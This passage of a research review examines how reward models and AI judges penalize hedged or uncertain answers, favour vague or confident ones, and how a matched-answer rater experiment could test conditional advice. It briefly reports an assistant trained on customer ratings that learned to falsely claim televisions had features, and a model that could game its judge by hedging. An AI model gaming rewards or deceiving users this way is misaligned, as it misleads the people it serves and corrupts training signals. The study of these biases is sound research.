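### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues also found a way to remove most of this penalty without retraining the reward model. A reward model turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last step converts them into a score. The repair changes the activations just before that step:

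1. Give the reward model several hundred questions, each with the same answer in a plain and a hedged version, and record the activations at the end of each answer.
2. Average the activations for the hedged answers and subtract the average for the plain ones. The questions and answers are otherwise identical, so the difference mostly reflects the hedge. Scaled to length one, it gives a direction, $p$.
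3. For each new answer with activations $h$, measure how far $h$ extends along $p$ and subtract that part:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

4. Convert the new activations into a score as usual.

Two versions of an answer that differ only along $p$ now get the same score. The table shows how the repair changed each model's results, averaged over the four sets of questions. A negative fall means the hedge slightly raised accuracy.

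| Reward model | Fall in accuracy from hedging the correct answer (points) | Fall after repair | How often a wrong answer does better with a hedge | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 5% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 13% | 64% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | -1.5 | 5% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 26% | 70% |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | -3.6 | 34% | 46% |

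DeBERTa's smaller penalty isn't much of an achievement, because it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones in the first place.

After the repair, how the models scored a hedged answer depended more on whether they could answer the question. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one 74% of the time when it had ranked that answer first, but only 23% when it hadn't. Before the repair, the figures were 99% and 87%. The reward model evidently contained some information about its own uncertainty, which the penalty on hedging had mostly hidden.

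The repair didn't make the models worse at ranking ordinary answers. Their average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. The repair also affected hedges that didn't use the original wording. In 257 comparisons where it changed a model's choice, the AI judge GPT-5.1 rated the answers' uncertainty on a scale from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones.

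Fein and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell hedged answers from plain ones using the reward models' activations. These classifiers scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. After the researchers removed a single direction from the activations, new classifiers scored only 0.52 to 0.56. The reward models therefore seem to represent this hedge in a fairly simple way, which is why a simple repair works.

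It is less clear how much the repair would help an assistant. Fein and colleagues used it to score answers but didn't train an assistant with the repaired models. They tested a similar repair for length by having reward models pick the best of 64 answers, but they didn't test the hedging repair this way. Almost all of their evidence on hedging comes from questions with one right answer, which most requests for advice don't have.

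The repair may also remove more than the hedge. In one Skywork model, the average score gap between good and bad answers on RewardBench2 fell from 20.2 to 5.2, though accuracy hardly changed. With smaller gaps, RLHF would change an assistant less unless developers rescaled the scores.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment that trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. Under the heaviest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The paper also surveys 30 published works on correcting such biases and finds that none reports enough evidence to show that it removed a bias instead of shifting it elsewhere. Penalizing length might also lead a model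 to drop the second branch of a conditional answer, although the experiment didn't measure that.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Reward models also favor answers that come with a high confidence score. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from an existing dataset that pairs a better answer with a worse one, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" with either a high score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even if the answer was the worse of its original pair.

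This could explain why assistants become overconfident during RLHF. On a set of common-sense questions, models that had gone through RLHF or a related method gave mostly high confidence scores, while their earlier versions gave a wider range. The test doesn't show that reward models mark down every numerical statement of uncertainty, though. "Confidence: 2" expresses strong self-doubt, unlike the "57% chance" that people rated highly in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments.

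Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the assistant is training:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here, $\hat r$ is the answer's score without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An initial score of 3 becomes 4.6 if the assistant states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 10%. An initial score of -1 becomes -2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 10%. High confidence therefore raises the score only when the answer is better than the running average.

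Both methods improved calibration. In one test on common-sense questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 17 percentage points after ordinary RLHF, 12 with the first method and 5 with the second. Accuracy stayed at about 77%.

But both corrections treat an answer as good if raters, or a reward model trained on their choices, prefer it. If 60% of raters choose "sign the lease" because they picture a renewal, the first correction could teach the reward model to favor "sign" with high confidence. The assistant's confidence would then reflect how popular the advice is, and the advice could still be wrong for many owners.

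A later method avoids this problem by using known right answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile only when:

$$p - (1-p)\lambda > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With $\lambda = 100$, which the paper suggests for medical diagnosis, the threshold is about 99%. This scoring rewards justified doubt but not conditional answers. If the correct answer is listed as "sign", a strict grader would mark "sign if the client renews; otherwise, wait" wrong, because it is neither the listed answer nor "I don't know".

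An AI judge's instructions can also fail to cover conditional answers. A scoring prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives "I don't know" 3 points out of 5 and a confident, entirely wrong answer 1. It lists refusals, confidence scores and words such as "probably" as signs of uncertainty, and treats answers without such signs as confident. A judge that followed the prompt literally would probably classify a conditional answer as confident. That might raise the answer's score, but the judge would still have to decide whether advice with two branches counts as correct.

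### How AI judges treat hedges

AI judges can mark down a hedged answer even when they are given the correct answer to compare it with. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports two tests of five judges. In the first, a judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was right. In the second, it chose which of two answers followed an instruction correctly. The researchers added common hedges to some answers and checked that the hedges didn't change whether the answers were right.

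The first two columns of figures cover correct answers written by GPT-4. The last two cover the choice between a correct and an incorrect answer.

| AI judge | Accepts correct answer, plain | Accepts correct answer, hedged | Picks correct answer, neither hedged | Picks correct answer, only it hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
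| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

The more capable judges were generally less sensitive to hedges, but not in every test. When checking hedged answers against a reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 19 points, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly. These judges are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

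The penalty can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two models. When Llama-3-70B compared ordinary answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, it chose GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. With hedges added only to GPT-4o's answers, that share fell to 22.8%.

People who checked answers against a reference showed almost no such bias. They were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. But only nine people took part, and they checked facts rather than choosing the answer they preferred. Raters without a reference may rely more on tone, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seemed to do. The experiment shows these AI judges were poor substitutes for human fact-checkers, but it doesn't show how ordinary raters react to hedges.

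Developers sometimes penalize hedges deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images, and an AI judge assesses the claims in each description. Because a model could game the judge by hedging systematically, the researchers set a limit on uncertain phrases based on the description's length and reduce the reward when the model exceeds it. One extra hedge cuts the reward by about 9.5%, and five cut it by about 39%. This seems a sensible precaution. A penalty on hedging is a bias only if it also penalizes doubt that is justified and useful to the reader.

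### Why vague answers can still do well

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models and AI judges score vague answers higher, which they should not do if they simply penalized all uncommitted answers. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions about language-technology research, then rewrite each answer to touch on many aspects of the topic without much detail on any. GPT-4o then rewrote each vague version to go deeper into the most relevant aspect at roughly the same length.

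The researchers compared the two rewritten versions with each other and left out the original. Any changes GPT-4o tends to make when it rewrites text would affect both versions, so those changes were less likely to be mistaken for an effect of vagueness.

In an example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer reads, "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

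Four reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time on average. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favored vague answers more than people did. Their largest disagreements with people were over vagueness and length.

The human judgments in this comparison are weaker evidence than they seem. Because the questions required expertise, three of the researchers judged the answers, and they knew what vagueness they were looking for. Some of the reward models' apparent preference for vagueness could also be a preference for lists. In the one pair that the paper prints at length, the specific answer is in prose and the vague one is a series of labeled points, a layout that the reward models strongly favored in another part of the study.

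Still, a reward model could both penalize "I'm not sure" and reward a vague answer without contradiction. "I'm not sure" admits doubt, while the sentence about exercise covers four benefits in a confident tone and so may look thorough. A judge also has little to fault in it, because each claim is too general to be clearly wrong. A reward model that relies on tone and coverage could score it well even though it tells the reader very little.

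Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the reward models on about 1,000 additional pairs. In each pair, they made the answer that raters had rejected vague and left the preferred answer unchanged. The models then chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often and disagreed with people about 23 points less often, while their scores on a general test barely changed. So reward models can learn to recognize vagueness if their training data contains clear examples of vague answers being rejected.

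### Which results apply to conditional answers?

None of these studies had a reward model or AI judge score a genuinely conditional answer. They measured a bias against hedges and low stated confidence, and whether it extends to conditions depends on which features of an answer lower its score.

The advice "If your largest client renews, sign. If it doesn't, keep renting by the month" expresses no doubt, so it should probably avoid most of the penalty Fein and colleagues found. The penalty is more likely to affect the bottom line, "Renewal seems likelier than not", or a branch that begins "you should probably".

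That prediction could be wrong, because the hedging direction covers more than one phrase. The repair also changed reward models' choices among ordinary answers with other wording, so the direction may partly reflect words such as "if" and "otherwise". Fein and colleagues didn't measure how far along this direction conditional answers lie.

The preference for vagueness probably applies best to poor conditional answers, such as "It depends on your finances, your growth plans and the local market." If reward models score advice as they scored answers to those research questions, training could push an assistant to list general considerations instead of naming the deciding fact.

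Reward models also differ in how they treat length. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct math solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. DeBERTa's accuracy at choosing the correct solution over a wrong one then rose from 50% to 84%, while the accuracy of AllenAI's model fell from 81% to 56%. The three Skywork models also became less accurate. Developers had trained the newer models not to favor long answers, and may have overcorrected. These results may not apply to conditional answers, because the longer solutions gave the same answer in more detail, while a second branch of advice about a lease adds only a sentence and says something new.

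Single answers can also be too short. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), GPT-4o gave low scores to one-word answers such as "yes" and "no" on contested questions, mainly because they were brief. An AI judge might prefer a conditional answer to "Sign the lease" for the same reason, which wouldn't show that it valued the conditions. The researchers acknowledge that judges don't normally see one-word answers.

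Assistants' behavior is consistent with a penalty on conditional answers but doesn't prove one exists. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested language models on questions that left out what they referred to. The models usually either asked for clarification or answered as if nothing were missing. Of the 471 replies that attempted an answer, only 27 (5.7%) first stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context, and 52% of the 471 were wrong. Reward models that mark conditions down could produce this pattern, but so could training data in which people seldom state conditions.

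## What experiment would isolate the penalty?

No published study seems to have compared single and conditional answers with matched content on questions about forecasts, strategies or plans. The closest work, *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020), reports six experiments with 3,867 people that tested only the adviser's conclusion. The adviser always described the options, then either recommended one or told people to follow their own preferences. The decisions included choosing a medical procedure, choosing a retirement plan and preparing an important presentation at work.

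People preferred advisers who made a recommendation. In the experiment that covered all three decisions, these advisers scored 5.26 out of 7 for helpfulness, compared with 4.25 for those who did not. When people compared two doctors, 67.5% chose the one who recommended a procedure.

In another experiment, discussing similar cases and what earlier clients had chosen also made advisers seem more helpful. It halved the advantage of making a recommendation, from 0.76 points of helpfulness to 0.38. Advisers who discussed cases but recommended nothing scored slightly higher (5.25) than those who made a recommendation without discussing cases (5.07). A conditional answer without an overall recommendation might also do fairly well if it helps people choose. However, none of these advisers said which option to take under which circumstances, so the experiments didn't test conditional answers.

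People may also want something different from an AI than from a human expert. Wiesenfeld and Nov found that, for advice on health and finance, people favored information plus a recommendation from human experts but information alone from AI. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI* points out that these are stated preferences, and that many people use AI systems that make decisions for them. A new experiment should therefore tell raters that the answers come from an AI, and record which answers they choose instead of asking what they generally want.

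### What else could explain the results?

Existing comparisons leave at least six other explanations for a low or high rating.

| Confound | Why it matters | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A second branch adds words, and raters often favor longer answers | Give all the answers the same number of words |
| Formatting | Chen and colleagues found that answers with more lists and headings scored higher | Write every answer as plain prose |
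| Hedging words | People mark down "I'm not sure" and "probably" | Use such words only in the hedged answer |
| Refusal | Raters often reject answers that avoid the question | Make every answer give advice |
| Correctness | Language models' hedged answers are wrong more often | Fix the payoffs, so that the best recommendation is known |
| Bottom line | People prefer human advisers who recommend something | Test conditional answers with and without one |

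Statistical corrections can't fully replace matched answers. Chen and colleagues found that the link between length and ratings was stronger for longer prompts and controversial topics, so a single correction for length would be too large for some questions and too small for others.

### Matched answers

Researchers have already matched advice closely in other experiments. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) kept the facts, numbers, recommendation and core reasoning the same while changing the style. For the design firm's lease, the answers could look like this:

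| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Single answer | "Sign the lease. Your largest client brings in over half of your income, and the new office gives you room to serve it." |
| Single answer with a probability | "Sign the lease. Your largest client brings in over half of your income, and there is a 60% chance that it will renew." |
| Conditional answer with a bottom line | "Sign the lease if your largest client renews; if it doesn't, keep renting by the month. If you have to decide today, sign." |
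| Conditional answer without a bottom line | "Sign the lease if your largest client, which brings in over half your income, renews; if it doesn't, keep renting by the month." |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but sign the lease. Your largest client brings in over half your income, and the new office gives you room." |

Each answer has 23 words. The most important comparison is between the single answer and the conditional answer with a bottom line, because both recommend signing today and only the conditional answer says when not to. Comparing the two conditional answers tests the effect of the bottom line. Comparing the single answer with the probability answer and the hedged answer would show whether Gaertig and Simmons's results for human advisers, in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, also hold for an AI.

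The match can't be perfect, since the single answer has to fill the space of the second branch with an extra reason. Raters might value that reason or see it as padding. Repeating some comparisons with just "Sign the lease" would show how much the extra reason affects ratings.

### What the raters know

The same answers can go to three groups of lay raters, who differ only in what they read about the client:

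- **User-side condition, uninformed rater:** the owner knows whether the client has renewed, but the rater doesn't.
- **User-side condition, informed rater:** the rater knows too. To match the 60% chance of renewal, 60% of this group read that the client has renewed and 40% that it has left.
- **Future condition:** the client will decide in the spring, so nobody knows.

Comparing the first two groups would show how much of any penalty comes from asking people who lack the relevant fact. A fourth group, people who advise small firms for a living, could judge the same answers without the fact. They should say which answer they think is better, not which one clients would like. When Kassirer and colleagues asked 127 physicians what patients would think, only about half expected patients to prefer a doctor who gave an opinion.

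### Choices, satisfaction and decisions

Raters would read two answers and choose between them. A second group of participants would play the owner and see only one answer, because someone who has read both can't show how either one affects a decision. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary of a meta-analysis, draws the same distinction between bystanders, who evaluate advice without acting on it, and decision-makers, who must decide whether to follow it.

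*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) offers a suitable procedure, in which participants read a personal-finance scenario, choose an option, see the AI's response and then submit a final choice. The new experiment should use neutral instructions, because the control group in that study was told that its AI adviser's approach had been shown to produce better decisions, which could have made people more willing to follow the advice.

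In the user-side version of the lease question, participants could open an email that says whether the client has renewed, so the experiment would show whether the conditional answer leads people to check. Participants would earn a bonus based on the lease payoffs used earlier. Researchers should score each decision by its expected value given what the participant could have found out, because an owner who signs on a 60% chance and loses the client may only have been unlucky.

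Participants would rate their satisfaction twice, before and after they learn what the client did. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *RLHS* why the timing might matter. They trained shopping assistants on the ratings of simulated customers. When customers rated the assistant before finding out whether their purchase met their needs, training raised satisfaction but made the purchases worse. One assistant learned to claim that televisions had a feature they lacked. When customers saw the outcome first, training improved both satisfaction and the quality of purchases.

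Kassirer and colleagues found no such change in an experiment where 805 people chose between real raffles. A recommendation improved people's opinion of the adviser only if they found the choice difficult, and learning the outcome didn't significantly change this. But the two studies tested different things. Customers who learn the outcome can catch a false claim, while the result of a raffle can't show that an honest recommendation was wrong when it was given.

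### How many comparisons?

A win rate of 45% is a sensible target. Under the RLHF formula given earlier, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a 45-to-55 vote would cut the share of conditional answers from 50% to about 12%. The number of independent comparisons needed to tell 45% from 50%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55}\right)^2}{(0.50 - 0.45)^2} \approx 780$$

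Comparisons aren't independent when the same people judge several pairs or several people judge the same pair. One rater may like conditions everywhere, and one question may suit them unusually well. If each rater judges $m_r$ pairs and each question receives $m_q$ votes, the number rises to:

$$n_{\text{total}} = 780 \times \left[1 + (m_r - 1)\rho_r + (m_q - 1)\rho_q\right]$$

Here, $\rho_r$ and $\rho_q$ measure how similar votes are within a rater and within a question. Suppose both are 0.05, which means win rates typically differ by about 11 points between raters and between questions. With 100 questions and 10 pairs per rater, the experiment needs about 1,800 comparisons, from 180 raters.

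On the same assumptions, an experiment with 39 or fewer questions could not support conclusions about questions in general, however many raters it used. The financial-advice study used eight scenarios, which would be far too few here.

Using a small group of raters is also risky, because one person can shift the result. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants offer useful help beyond what the user asked for, eight people made 144 comparisons between two kinds of reply. They chose one kind 79.9% of the time. Excluding one rater, who had worked too fast to meet a preset standard, raised the figure to 89.5%.

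The main comparison with all three groups of lay raters would take about 5,400 votes. At two minutes per vote and $14 an hour, the raters' wages would come to about $2,500. Comparing the groups with each other would cost more, because detecting a five-point difference between two groups takes about 1,560 independent comparisons in each. Adding experts and the decision experiment would also raise the cost, but the cost hardly explains why nobody has done this.

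### Would raters choose the same answer again?

People often change their minds about which answer is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better", but only 58.6% of those marked "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance.

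With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement could easily be 60% or 75%. If it is 68%, and each person has a stable preference but sometimes picks the other answer by mistake, then one vote in five is a mistake. Mistakes pull win rates toward 50%, so if 45% of people truly preferred the conditional answer, it would win about 47% of votes. Detecting that would take about 2,200 independent comparisons instead of 780. The 47% matters for predicting what a reward model will learn, because the model is trained only on the votes, while the 45% matters for judging what people want.

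Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often rate answers without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever they notice. They examined 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which the same person rated identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% of these cases to having no real preference. One person, for example, rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 32% to preferences formed on the spot. In one such case, a person rated a neutral answer about a celebrity 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. A conditional answer can easily seem balanced or evasive too.

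These percentages don't show how common empty ratings are, because they describe only cases picked for their inconsistency, and the researchers decided the categories by their own judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' errors can lean in one direction, in which case they wouldn't cancel out over many raters. In a dataset of harm ratings, less consistent raters judged prompts less harmful, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inattentive raters of advice might similarly favor whichever answer is easier to take in.

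The experiment should show some pairs again a few days later, with the answers in the opposite order, and let raters say that two answers are equally good. Repeating pairs won't reveal whether raters consistently mean different things by "better", such as more informative or clearer about what to do. Asking "Which answer would you rather receive if you had to make this decision?" would make such differences less likely.

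### Scoring the same pairs with reward models

Reward models and AI judges can then score the same pairs. Two measures from Bharadwaj and colleagues would work well here. The first is how often a model scores the conditional answer higher, which would show whether it penalizes conditions. The second is how often its preference differs from that of the majority of human raters, whose judgments a reward model should imitate.

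The experiment should run each pair through the reward model twice, once with the original question and once with "Our largest client has already renewed" added. The added fact makes the second branch useless, so the conditional answer deserves a lower score in that version. A model that lowers the score equally in both versions is penalizing the answer's form, regardless of whether the condition matters. Reward models may well fail this test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, models given facts about a user predicted that user's choices only 58.8% of the time on average.

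### What the results would mean

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The conditional answer loses even with a bottom line, in all three groups of lay raters | Raters dislike conditions themselves |
| It loses only without a bottom line | Raters want a recommendation, and adding one removes the penalty |
| It loses only to "Sign the lease", not to the 23-word single answer | Raters dislike the extra reading |
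| It loses among uninformed raters but not among informed ones | Developers are asking the wrong people |
| The hedge loses but the conditional answer doesn't | Findings about hedges don't carry over to conditions |
| It loses among raters, but owners who read it decide better | The penalty is a bias |
| It loses among raters, and owners who read it decide no better | The low rating may be deserved |
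| Raters are evenly split, but reward models favor the single answer | The penalty comes from training, not from raters |

An even split among raters could mean that they don't care about conditions, or that half firmly prefer answers with conditions and half firmly prefer answers without them. The repeated pairs would distinguish these cases, because raters who don't care would repeat their choice about half the time, while raters with firm views would nearly always repeat it.
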